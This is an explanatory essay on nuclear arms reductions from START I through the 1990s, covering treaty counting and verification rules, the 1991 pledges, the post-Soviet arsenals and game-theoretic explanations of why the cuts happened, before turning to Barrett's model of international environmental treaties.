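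The 308 original SS-18s could carry 3,080 warheads, enough to aim two at each of about 1,000 American silos and keep another thousand in reserve. The 154 left after the cut could cover only 770 silos with two warheads each. Other Soviet missiles could have covered the rest, so the cut made a disarming strike harder but still possible. No comparable limit applied specifically to the accurate new missiles on American submarines, and *Negotiating Primacy* argues that START I reflected Washington's idea of strategic stability rather than Moscow's.

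### Counted warheads and real ones

Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, so START I assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads and counted every deployed missile of that type as carrying that number, regardless of its actual load. For a new type, the number was the most warheads the missile had released, or simulated releasing, in a flight test.

A country might still have tested a large missile with one small warhead, declared it a single-warhead weapon and added more warheads later. To prevent this kind of breakout, negotiators set a minimum warhead count equal to 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a lightest tested warhead of 150 kilograms would count as having at least five warheads, because 800/150 is 5.3.

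Each side could also lower the number of warheads counted on some existing missiles, by up to four per missile and 1,250 in all. If it removed more than two from a missile, it had to destroy the platform that had held them and fit a new one, which made it harder to put the warheads back.

The rules for bombers were much looser. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) estimates that the Soviet Bear H16 bomber carried 16 nuclear cruise missiles. START I counted it as one delivery vehicle with eight warheads, so half its load fell outside the limit of 6,000. The treaty counted each of the first 180 Soviet bombers with long-range cruise missiles as eight warheads, and any beyond that by the number of missiles they could carry. The first 150 American bombers of this kind counted as ten warheads each but could carry up to 20. A bomber equipped only for bombs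 and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, although Norris and Cochran estimate that an American B-1B carried eight bombs.

These rules could leave a large gap between the counted and the real total. Suppose that the United States had filled its quota like this:

| | Counted warheads | Possible load |
|---|---|---|
| **Ballistic missiles** | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| **90 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each** | 900 | 1,800 |
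| **200 bombers with eight bombs each** | 200 | 1,600 |
| **Total** | 6,000 | 8,300 |

Treating bombers leniently was defensible. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack, and a lenient rule gave both governments a reason to keep weapons on them instead of on fast missiles. The rule also favored the United States, which had the larger bomber force.

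Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991)* estimates that the treaty's limit of 6,000 warheads led to a real reduction of 15 per cent for the United States and 25 per cent for the Soviet Union. This is less than the 40 to 50 per cent implied by NTI's figure of 10,000 to 12,000 strategic warheads on each side in 1991. Neither country had to destroy any warheads, so a country that destroyed a silo could keep the warheads from its missile. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) notes that nuclear treaties have traditionally not covered warheads in storage.

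### Checking a limit above zero

START I's negotiators required many small declarations so that cheating on the overall limits would be easier to prove. Each government told the other how many missiles and launchers it had at each base, then reported any changes. These messages went through special communication centres in the two capitals, and the receiving side had to acknowledge each one within an hour.

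Inspectors could then check a base against its declared numbers, or open the front of a missile to confirm that it carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. One missile with too many was enough to prove a violation, without a count of the whole arsenal. If a country overloaded one missile in ten, inspectors who opened ten at random in a year would have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one overloaded missile.

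Mobile ICBMs, which the American delegation had tried to ban in 1972, were now legal under tight restrictions. Road-mobile launchers had to stay in areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each, except when they left for stated purposes such as routine movements. After an exercise in which the launchers scattered, inspectors could visit a base and check that the launchers there and those still away did not together exceed the declared number. Every mobile missile also had its own identifying mark. Inspectors could visit certain sites where they suspected secret assembly of mobile missiles.

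The two governments also agreed to share telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. Neither could encrypt or jam these signals, except in a few tests each year, and each had to give the other a recording afterwards. Telemetry helped the other side work out a missile's throw-weight and the number of warheads it had released, and the counting rules depended on these figures.

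START I did not take effect until December 1994, because the Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates full implementation to 2001. The treaty remained in force until December 2009.

### The pledges of September and October 1991

START I did not cover short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, naval depth charges and the warheads of battlefield missiles. The Soviet Union had thousands of them, many outside Russia. In August 1991 a failed coup by a group of Soviet officials left Gorbachev weakened. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* explains that Bush acted partly out of concern that the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal.

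On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical weapons and remove tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) also reports a cut of about two thirds in gravity bombs. Those based in Europe were cut by about half. On 5 October Gorbachev promised to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, mines and tactical missile warheads and to take tactical weapons off ships. He also announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests and said that the Soviet Union would cut its counted strategic warheads to 5,000 instead of the 6,000 allowed by START I. In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin repeated and extended the pledges on Russia's behalf.

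Bush also took American bombers off alert, ending a practice that dated from the 1950s and that Gromyko had complained about in 1958. Norris and Cochran estimate that about 30 per cent of the bomber force had been on alert, carrying 36 per cent of the American strategic weapons ready for immediate use. Gorbachev promised the same for Soviet bombers, but he gave up little because the Soviet Union had never kept its bombers on alert.

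According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016), a few American officials prepared Bush's initiative in three weeks. START I had taken nine years. But the National Security Archive (2016) traces some of the initiative's ideas to proposals that Gorbachev had made years before.

The American government carried out its main promises quickly. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) puts the stockpile at 19,008 warheads in September 1991, three days after Bush's speech, and at 10,979 in September 1994, before START I entered into force. Over the next seven years, as the two countries carried out the treaty, the American stockpile fell by only 453 warheads. This comparison somewhat understates START I's effect, since both governments had begun to retire launchers before the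 treaty required it, and the stockpile figures include warheads in storage. Even so, the Union of Concerned Scientists credits the pledges with most of the early fall, and the Department of Energy says that the United States has cut its tactical weapons by more than 90 per cent since 1991.

Russia's record is much less certain. Eli Corin, a researcher on nuclear proliferation, describes the pledges as politically but not legally binding, and as impossible to verify. Neither government had to say how many tactical weapons it had at the start. Russia later said that it had cut its tactical arsenal by three quarters, but without a starting figure this does not show how many weapons it cut. American officials have accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Russia still has 1,794 tactical warheads.

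In the inspection game, it takes fewer inspections to deter a country that has less to gain from cheating, which may be why both presidents could accept such loose terms. By September 1991 Germany had reunited and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance in Eastern Europe, had dissolved. American artillery shells in western Germany could now hit little except Germany, so the United States had almost nothing to gain by hiding some. Russia soon had more to gain, because tactical weapons became more useful to it as its conventional forces decayed in the 1990s, and nobody had the right to check whether it had kept them.

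### The weapons outside Russia

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its strategic weapons were in four countries. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, which would have made it the third-largest nuclear power, and Kazakhstan had about 1,400. Belarus had 81 mobile missiles with one warhead each. Moscow kept the launch codes, but the new states could try to take control of the weapons on their territory. The tactical weapons were easier to move, and by May 1992 the army had taken them all to Russia.

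That month, in Lisbon, the four countries and the United States signed a protocol that made all four parties to START I. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons. The preamble to a 1993 follow-up treaty, reproduced in Interkomitet's *START II*, repeats that commitment, though the treaty never took effect. Ukraine held out longest because its parliament wanted protection against Russia and compensation for the warheads, which contained valuable uranium.

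In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia for dismantling and Russia would send back fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations. The United States would pay Russia $60 million in advance towards the fuel and give Ukraine at least $175 million to help dismantle its missiles and silos. In the first ten months Ukraine was to deliver 200 warheads and Russia 100 tonnes of uranium fuel. Dividing the bargain into smaller exchanges let either side stop if the other failed to deliver.

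In Budapest on 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. They made similar promises to Belarus and Kazakhstan. American officials insisted on the word "assurances" instead of "guarantees" because the United States was not committing to defend Ukraine. Ukraine joined the NPT the same day, which removed Russia's last objection to START I, and START I came into force.

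USAFacts' *How many nuclear weapons does the US have* dates the end of the inherited arsenals to 1995 in Kazakhstan and 1996 in Belarus and Ukraine. Once the last warheads had left, Ukraine had nothing more to withhold if Russia broke its word. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. It is hard to say how much protection Ukraine had given up, since it would have had to gain control of the weapons and then maintain them without Russian help, probably under sanctions.

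The United States also paid for much of the dismantling in Russia. In November 1991 Congress approved a proposal by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to spend up to $400 million from the defence budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The programme, later called Cooperative Threat Reduction, paid contractors to cut up bombers and submarines and blow up silos, and supplied safer railway wagons and storage for warheads. The United States was acting like the businessman Schelling had imagined, who buys a padlock for a partner he distrusts.

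In 1993 Russia also agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, diluted for use as reactor fuel. The last shipment arrived in 2013. Under the usual assumption of 25 kilograms per warhead, this was the uranium from 20,000 warheads. START I gave the United States no right to check whether Russia was destroying warheads, but the uranium deliveries provided some evidence that it was.

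### The treaties of 1995 and 1996

The NPT allows five countries to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire them, and in return the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty came into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

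In May 1995 more than 170 countries agreed, without a vote, to make the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. The nuclear powers had wanted this, but many other members would have preferred to renew the treaty for fixed periods, because the threat not to renew gave them a way to press for disarmament. They gave up that threat in return for stronger reviews every five years, a resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, and a list of disarmament goals. The extension was binding immediately, while the nuclear powers still had to carry out their promises. The deep cuts then under way made those promises easier to believe.

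One goal was to finish negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests by the end of 1996. Negotiators met the deadline, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. Verification had improved greatly since 1963, when the three governments argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, reports that the treaty's network of more than 300 monitoring stations has detected all six North Korean tests. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

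The test ban treaty can take effect only if 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors, ratify it, so any one of them can block it. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would do so would be only about 10 per cent. The NPT had needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other countries. India had already said in June 1996 that it would not sign the test ban, but it stayed on the list of 44. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine of the 44 had not ratified as of September 2026, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

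### How far the stockpiles fell

A warhead can be retired long before it is dismantled, so the table separates usable warheads, including those in reserve, from retired ones that are still intact.

| | All warheads | Retired | Usable | Usable American warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1986** | 70,300 | 4,300 | 66,000 | 23,317 |
| **1991** | 54,000 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 46,000 to 48,000 | 19,008 |
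| **1996** | 37,000 | 12,000 to 15,000 | 22,000 to 25,000 | 11,011 |
| **2013** | 17,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 4,804 |
| **2026** | 12,187 | 2,442 | 9,745 | 3,700 |

The totals for 1986 and 2026 come from Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, and those for 2013 from Kristensen and Norris. The totals for 1991 and 1996 come from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a copy of an American table. They seem to include retired Russian warheads but may leave out retired American ones, which is why there are ranges. The figures for retired warheads up to 1996 come from the Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998), and the one for 1986 covers only the Soviet Union. The figures in the American column come from the Department of Energy, except the one for 2026, which is an estimate.

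Outside researchers have estimated the American stockpile fairly accurately. In 2013 Kristensen and Norris put the usable stockpile at about 4,650 warheads, within 4 per cent of the number the government later released. They had far less information about Russia, and Brookings warns of great uncertainty about Russian tactical weapons.

About three quarters of the fall in usable warheads between 1986 and 2026 had happened by 1996. Dismantling was slower, especially in Russia, where Brookings estimates that the number of retired warheads rose from about 5,400 in 1991 to 12,300 in 1996. The United States dismantled more than 1,000 warheads in each fiscal year from 1994 to 1996.

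Kristensen and colleagues note that officials often credit recent treaties with reductions that mostly happened in the 1990s. The world total of nuclear warheads still falls each year, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 during 2025.

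## Why the cuts happened

Researchers disagree about why the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals so deeply between 1986 and 1996. Some think the superpowers matched each other's restraint, or that Soviet concessions convinced American leaders that Moscow had no aggressive plans. Others point to economic and political change inside the two countries. Still others argue that the United States never stopped competing and used the negotiations to gain an advantage. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they differ about who moved first, why, and who gained.

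### Reciprocity

A few acts of restraint can grow into large cuts if each government responds in kind to the other's behaviour. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), the political scientists Goldstein and Freeman noted that game theorists, psychologists and statisticians had all recommended a strategy of making cooperative first moves and then responding to what the other side does. Critics doubted that governments behave this way, since a ministry may do roughly the same thing from month to month whatever its rivals are doing.

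Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, tested these possibilities statistically. They used event data, which coders produce by reading news reports and scoring each government's actions towards another from very hostile to very friendly. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each country's behaviour from its own past behaviour and that of the others. A country is following a routine if only its own past helps the prediction, but is probably responding to its rival if the rival's past helps too.

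Suppose each month's Soviet score equalled half the previous month's Soviet score plus a fifth of the previous month's American score. A single American gesture worth 10 points would raise the Soviet score by 2 points the next month, then by 1, then by half a point, and so on, for a total of 4 points. If the Soviet Union ignored American behaviour, the one fifth would be zero and the gesture would not change the Soviet score.

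Goldstein and Freeman included China because most earlier studies had covered only the superpowers, and a Soviet move towards Washington might be a reaction to Beijing. They found that all three countries followed a fairly stable mixture of routine and reciprocity. In their book, which covers 1948 to 1989, they describe relations as improving in recent decades by "two steps forward, one step back".

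This evidence supports the idea that cooperation by one superpower tended to bring some cooperation from the other. It is weaker evidence about nuclear cuts, because event data put speeches, trade deals and troop movements on a single scale, and the period covered ends before START I and the pledges of 1991. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010) review the wider research in *Reciprocity in International Studies* and report mixed evidence that states use reciprocal strategies. Models that treat arms races as a series of reactions have also had little empirical support.

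The best known of those models, which the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in 1939, also shows that reciprocity can spread cuts from one country to its rival, but that something else has to start them. Suppose that each year a country adds 0.3 weapons for every weapon its rival has, gives up half of its own because of their cost, and adds another 100 out of hostility or ambition. Two such countries settle at 500 weapons each. If the 100 falls to 60 in one country, that country settles at 375 weapons and its rival at 425, even though the rival's own 100 has not changed.

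### Reassurance

Two tit-for-tat players can cooperate without trusting each other, because each can punish the other later. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed instead that concessions work by changing what the rival believes. He argued that a state can reassure its rival with a costly signal, an action that shows its intentions because a state with other intentions would not take it.

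*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a version of the model in which a state may be peaceful or aggressive, and only the state itself knows which. A peaceful state gets 2 points from mutual cooperation and 1 from defecting while the other cooperates, as in a Stag Hunt. For an aggressive state, these two payoffs are reversed, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both types get 0 from mutual defection and −1 from cooperating alone.

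Let *t* be the chance that the rival is peaceful. In a single round, a peaceful state cooperates only if *t* is at least one half, the usual threshold in a Stag Hunt with evenly spaced payoffs. If *t* is one quarter, two peaceful states will both defect.

Kydd added an earlier round in which less may be at stake. Suppose that only peaceful states cooperate in that round, and they cooperate again in the second only if both sides cooperated in the first. An aggressive state could pretend to be peaceful in the first round to exploit its rival in the second. Whether this is worth doing depends on how important the first round is. If *t* is one quarter, the expected payoffs over both rounds are as follows.

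| Importance of the first round relative to the second | Peaceful state cooperates first | Peaceful state defects first | Aggressive state cooperates first | Aggressive state defects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **0.75** | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| **2** | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

When the first round is worth a fifth of the second, both peaceful and aggressive states do better to cooperate, so a rival learns nothing from a concession. When the first round is worth twice the second, even a peaceful state finds cooperation too dangerous. When it is worth three quarters of the second, a peaceful state gains by cooperating and an aggressive one loses. A rival that sees a concession of this size can conclude that the other side is peaceful, and the two can then cooperate on the more important issue.

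The concession works if the importance of the first round is between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). This range narrows from 0.5–1 when *t* is one quarter to 0.2–0.25 when *t* is one tenth. Kydd concluded that two peaceful states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. Sceptics reply that real governments will rarely find a step that they can risk taking and that is still large enough to convince the other side.

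Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly students, who played for small sums. Concessions affected beliefs as predicted, but more weakly. Peaceful players made just under 60 per cent of the cooperative moves in the first round when that round was worth a fifth of the second, and almost 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much. But when players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a peaceful partner, pairs of peaceful players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the first round was of moderate importance.

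Gorbachev's early offers risked too little to meet Kydd's condition. Even an aggressive government could have proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, as he did in January 1986, because the plan's drafters expected the United States to refuse. The INF Treaty fits the condition better because the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States and accepted inspectors on its territory. But Soviet long-range missiles could still cover the same European targets, and American intelligence agencies thought the treaty did not reduce the Soviet ability to fight a nuclear war. Two later steps would have been harder for an expansionist government to take. Gorbachev began to withdraw Soviet troops from Afghanistan in spring 1988, and that December he announced large cuts in Soviet conventional forces in Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return.

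Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* examines which of these steps changed American minds. Reagan and Shultz began to reconsider Soviet intentions in 1987, partly because Gorbachev accepted the American terms for the INF Treaty. The withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's proposals in 1988 for contested elections and independent courts then persuaded them that the change was real. In Moscow that spring, Reagan said his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era".

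Some of the evidence that influenced Reagan involved little sacrifice by the Soviet Union. He liked Gorbachev, and he took it as a good sign when Soviet citizens whose names he had passed on were allowed to emigrate. Other Americans drew different conclusions from the same concessions. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until November 1987, still thought in 1990 that neither the INF Treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan proved that Moscow had given up its aggressive aims. The intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions mainly from Soviet weapons, and did not revise their view until at least mid-1989. Kydd's model assumes that both sides agree on how much a state gives up when it makes a concession, but these officials did not agree with Moscow about that.

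The political scientist Sebastian Rosato rejects the reassurance explanation. His book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* argues that great powers can rarely be confident of each other's intentions, and that Soviet and American leaders remained acutely uncertain from 1985 to 1990. The intelligence estimates support this view, but Reagan's public and private remarks about Gorbachev count against it, at least for Reagan himself.

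Reassurance explains the friendlier relations that followed the INF Treaty better than it explains the treaty itself. Reagan signed the treaty in December 1987, several months before he was convinced that Soviet aims had changed. He had also proposed much the same bargain in 1981, when he thought the Soviet Union wanted to dominate the world. He could therefore accept the treaty without trusting Gorbachev.

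### Economic strain, new thinking and protest

Kydd's model starts with a peaceful state and does not explain how the Soviet Union became one. According to Lebow's *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective* (1999), Western and Russian scholars agree that Gorbachev's domestic and foreign policies were the immediate cause of the Cold War's end, but disagree about why he adopted them.

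The Soviet economy gave Gorbachev a strong reason to cut nuclear arms. In February 1988 he said that the country could not solve the problems of perestroika, his programme of economic reform, without significantly reducing military spending. By the summer of 1991 the economy was much worse, and he hoped for Western aid from a meeting of the G7, the group of leading industrial democracies. In *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the historian James Cameron argues that this hope led Gorbachev to hurry to settle the last disputes over START I.

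But economic strain can lead to different policies. The Soviet economy had been in serious trouble since the mid-1970s, yet Gorbachev's predecessors built the SS-20s and walked out of the talks in 1983. American intelligence analysts also attributed Gorbachev's offers to the economy, but concluded that he wanted a pause in which to rebuild Soviet power. The historian Suri accepts that earlier crises narrowed leaders' choices, but argues that the outcome still depended on their decisions and remained uncertain until the end.

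Gorbachev's beliefs help explain why he chose cuts. His "new thinking" held that neither superpower could make itself safe by making the other less safe. In May 1987 he told the Politburo that the enemy would not attack if it expected unacceptable retaliation. If the Soviets started counting "they have a rifle, we have a rifle", he said, they could forget about building socialism. On this reasoning, he could give up more weapons than Reagan without having to trust him, as long as enough Soviet missiles would survive an attack to retaliate.

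In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista traces some of these ideas to Soviet and American scientists and doctors who had met for years at private conferences. He argues that they influenced Soviet policy on nuclear tests, missile defence and conventional forces. In 1986, for example, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences arranged for American seismologists to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet system gave such people few ways to influence policy, but if they convinced the leader, he could impose their ideas on everyone else.

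This account fits Gorbachev's test moratorium and his decision to stop making a treaty depend on limits to SDI, which Soviet scientists doubted would work. It is harder to show that the scientists changed his mind rather than just supplying arguments for a course he already preferred.

The nuclear freeze movement in the United States called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In April 1982 the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told Reagan he needed a dramatic proposal to stop the movement's momentum and "put you on the side of the Angels". The next month Reagan proposed cutting each side's missile warheads by at least a third. In December the House of Representatives voted 245 to 176 against funding production of the MX missile, which freeze campaigners had lobbied against.

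The movement helped to push Reagan into proposing cuts, but did little to determine what the United States would accept. In 1983 a presidential commission recommended 100 MX missiles, a smaller mobile missile with one warhead, and arms control. This package won over enough members of Congress to save a reduced MX programme, in return for changes to the American negotiating position that *Negotiating Primacy* calls mostly cosmetic. Gorbachev still expected Western public opinion to force concessions from Reagan, but by 1985 the protests had passed their peak and Reagan was under less pressure than Gorbachev to reach an agreement.

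### Competition by negotiation

Cameron mainly argues that the United States competed throughout the START negotiations and largely won. Both governments said they wanted strategic stability, but they meant different things by it. The Soviet version was closer to that of Schelling and Halperin, who had wanted both sides to be able to retaliate after an attack. The Americans treated heavy Soviet missiles as the main danger and said little about their own new weapons that could also destroy missile silos. Cameron compares the two sides' positions in 1985 with the final treaty.

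| | American position in 1985 | Soviet position in 1985 | START I |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missile defence** | No new limits | New limits as a condition of cuts in offensive weapons | No new limits |
| **Heavy ICBMs** | Stricter limits than on other weapons | No special limits | Stricter limits, with half of them eliminated |
| **Sea-launched cruise missiles** | No limits | A ban on those with a range above 600 km | A separate ceiling of 880 nuclear missiles, with no verification |
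| **Air-launched cruise missiles** | Allowed | A ban on those with a range above 600 km | Allowed under lenient counting rules |
| **Mobile ICBMs** | Banned | Allowed | Allowed with restrictions |

*Negotiating Primacy* counts three of these outcomes as American wins, the one on sea-launched missiles as a compromise that favoured the United States, and only the last as a Soviet win. That win was limited because the rules that made mobile missiles easier to count also made them easier to find and attack.

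The Soviet retreat on missile defence took four years. In 1985 Moscow wanted to ban all space weapons. In May 1986 it asked instead for a promise that neither side would leave the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years, and at Reykjavik it reduced the period to 10 years. In September 1989 it agreed to sign START without any new commitment on defences. It could only declare that it might leave START if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

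The United States refused to make similar concessions on sea-launched cruise missiles, which it planned to put on about 100 submarines and 90 ships. The missiles were accurate and flew too low to give much warning. The Soviet Union proposed a limit of 400 on each side, and later 1,000, counting both nuclear and conventional missiles. American officials rejected any limit on conventional missiles, and Marshal Akhromeyev accused them of using "legal instruments to achieve military superiority".

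The treaty also allowed the United States to deploy the Trident II, a submarine missile accurate enough to destroy silos, and the B-2 stealth bomber. American officials believed the counting rules would let the United States deploy as many as 9,500 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,000. A Soviet analysis estimated a smaller gap, of 8,336 to 7,380.

Private remarks support Cameron's reading. An internal Soviet analysis concluded that the American proposals would break up Soviet forces while leaving American ones alone, and American officials privately took the same view. "We want to affect their force structure," Admiral William Crowe, the top American military officer, told Reagan. American officials also conceded among themselves that mobile missiles were more likely to survive an attack, which should have made them stabilising, but they objected to these missiles partly because the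 United States could not target them.

Most historians have judged START I more favourably. Michael Krepon's history of arms control places it at the "apogee" of the field's success in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Defenders of the treaty can point to the real cuts it brought on both sides and to its preamble, which commits both to strategic stability. Some Russian and American specialists also credit the negotiations with giving the two governments a better shared understanding of what "strategic stability" means.

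Much of Cameron's evidence is compatible with this reading, because an agreement can be both cooperative and unequal, like either of the treaties in Fearon's bargaining problem. To show that START I was not cooperative, Cameron would have to show that it left the Soviet Union worse off than no treaty would have. Gorbachev and the experts in his foreign ministry did not think it did. The experts considered missiles in silos vulnerable and wanted to rely more on mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. Cameron accepts that the heavy SS-18 was a legitimate target for cuts under any version of stability, because it was dangerous and easy to attack. He objects that the treaty applied this reasoning to Soviet missiles while largely exempting accurate American ones.

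Cameron's case is therefore strong on who got the better terms, but weaker against the claim that both sides benefited.

### Unequal concessions, unmatched moves and cuts without treaties

Gorbachev complained to the American secretary of state, James Baker, that compared with Soviet moves, "American concessions are just sunflower seeds". This imbalance is hard to reconcile with strict reciprocity, but it fits reassurance, in which the side under suspicion has to make the greater sacrifice. However, if American trust had driven the negotiations, the terms should have become more equal once Reagan and Shultz changed their minds in 1988. Instead, the Soviet Union made two of its largest remaining concessions, on missile defence and sea-launched cruise missiles, in September 1989.

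Cameron concludes that the United States prevailed because it could hold out longer. In Fearon's model, a side that needs an agreement soon should accept worse terms than one that can wait. The failing Soviet economy put Gorbachev in that weaker bargaining position, so economic strain can help explain the terms of START I even if it does not fully explain why he wanted a treaty.

The United States did not match several Soviet moves, including the test moratorium, which lasted about a year and a half. A tit-for-tat player would have given up much sooner. Experiments have given mixed results on whether such patience works. Lindskold found that GRIT brought more cooperation than tit-for-tat, but in a 1971 experiment that Crescenzi and colleagues describe, the psychologist Warner Wilson found that tit-for-tat did better than two more forgiving versions of itself.

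According to the Wilson Center's *The Malta Summit and US-Soviet Relations*, some see Bush's meeting with Gorbachev in December 1989 as central to the peaceful end of the Cold War, while others see it as a missed opportunity by a president too cautious to respond to Soviet arms control initiatives.

The pledges of autumn 1991 are the best example of reciprocity, because Gorbachev answered Bush so quickly. But Bush acted partly because he worried about who would control Soviet weapons, and many American tactical weapons had already lost their purpose. Political change created the opportunity for these cuts, and reciprocity helped extend them to both sides.

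In September 1991, two months after signing START I, Bush removed nuclear cruise missiles from ships and submarines, though no treaty required it. A country seeking every possible nuclear advantage would have kept them. But US officials had cared most about the conventional version, which had just proved useful in the war against Iraq. A pledge let the United States remove the nuclear missiles without accepting limits on the conventional ones, and left it free to reverse the decision later.

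The evidence suggests that deep cuts became possible after 1985 mainly because of political change in the Soviet Union. American bargaining power then shaped the terms, and Soviet concessions gradually persuaded some American leaders that the change would last. Reciprocity mattered most in 1991, when each side had less to lose by giving up weapons. It remains unclear how much economic need influenced Gorbachev compared with his own beliefs, because both pushed him in the same direction.

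### What theory contributed

Most of the models in this section were published after the events. Kydd's appeared in 2000, and Goldstein and Freeman's statistics appeared as the Cold War was ending. Axelrod's and Osgood's work was available in time, but a negotiator could return a concession or make a first gesture without having read either. The positions that *Negotiating Primacy* quotes from American records and Soviet memoirs concern numbers of warheads, survival after an attack and the politics of getting a treaty approved. None of them depends on a payoff table or an equilibrium. They give no sign that a game model shaped the terms, though they do not prove that no official used one. O'Neill reached a similar conclusion about the strategists of the 1950s and 1960s.

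Strategic stability, by contrast, appears throughout the negotiations. American supporters of arms control had used Schelling and Halperin's arguments since the late 1960s. Reagan did not mention stability when he proposed the START talks in November 1981, but adopted the word in 1982 as criticism of his nuclear policy grew. The Soviet government began to use it more actively in 1983 to attack SDI, and in January 1985 the two sides made "strengthening strategic stability" an official aim of their talks. One Soviet general remarked that the Americans' new concept of stability amounted to a concern with Soviet heavy missiles.

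Cameron concludes that stability had no significant independent effect on the outcome, because both governments used the word to defend aims they already had. His own evidence suggests it had a somewhat larger effect. Appeals to stability helped Reagan win votes in Congress for the MX, and Soviet foreign ministry experts supported cuts in heavy missiles because they thought vulnerable missiles made war more likely.

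Those experts may have learned this from their own research rather than from American theorists. Soviet military researchers had worried since the late 1960s that accurate American missiles with several warheads could destroy Soviet ICBMs in their silos. Yuri Mozzhorin, the head of a Soviet missile institute, later recalled telling Brezhnev that only a guaranteed ability to retaliate would deter an attack and keep the peace. His argument closely resembled Schelling's, but it came from studying what American warheads could do to Soviet silos. The Soviet Union began to deploy missiles in stronger silos in 1974.

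## Ozone, climate and biological weapons, 1972 to the present

The nuclear cuts depended mainly on two governments, and each could answer the other's cheating by building more weapons. Climate change and damage to the ozone layer involve nearly 200 countries, which makes free riding much harder to punish. Yet those countries have almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy ozone, while greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising. Most of them have also joined separate treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors.

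### How many countries a treaty can hold

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Barrett (1998) worked out how many countries can sustain a treaty that no court enforces. Suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that acts alone loses 2.5, so none does. If 200 countries all acted, each would gain 196.5.

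In Barrett's model, countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then choose what is best for the group, while each outsider chooses for itself and does nothing. If *k* members act, each gets *k* − 3.5. This is positive only if *k* is at least 4, so a smaller group also does nothing.

| Members | Each member's payoff | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0 | 0 |
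| **4** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **5** | 1.5 | 4 |
| **10** | 6.5 | 9 |

If one of four members leaves, the other three stop acting and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0, so all four stay. If one of five leaves, the other four keep acting and the leaver gets 4 instead of 1.5. For the same reason, no outsider would join as the fifth member. The stable number is therefore four, whether the world has ten countries or 200. In general, it is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of acting divided by the benefit to each country.

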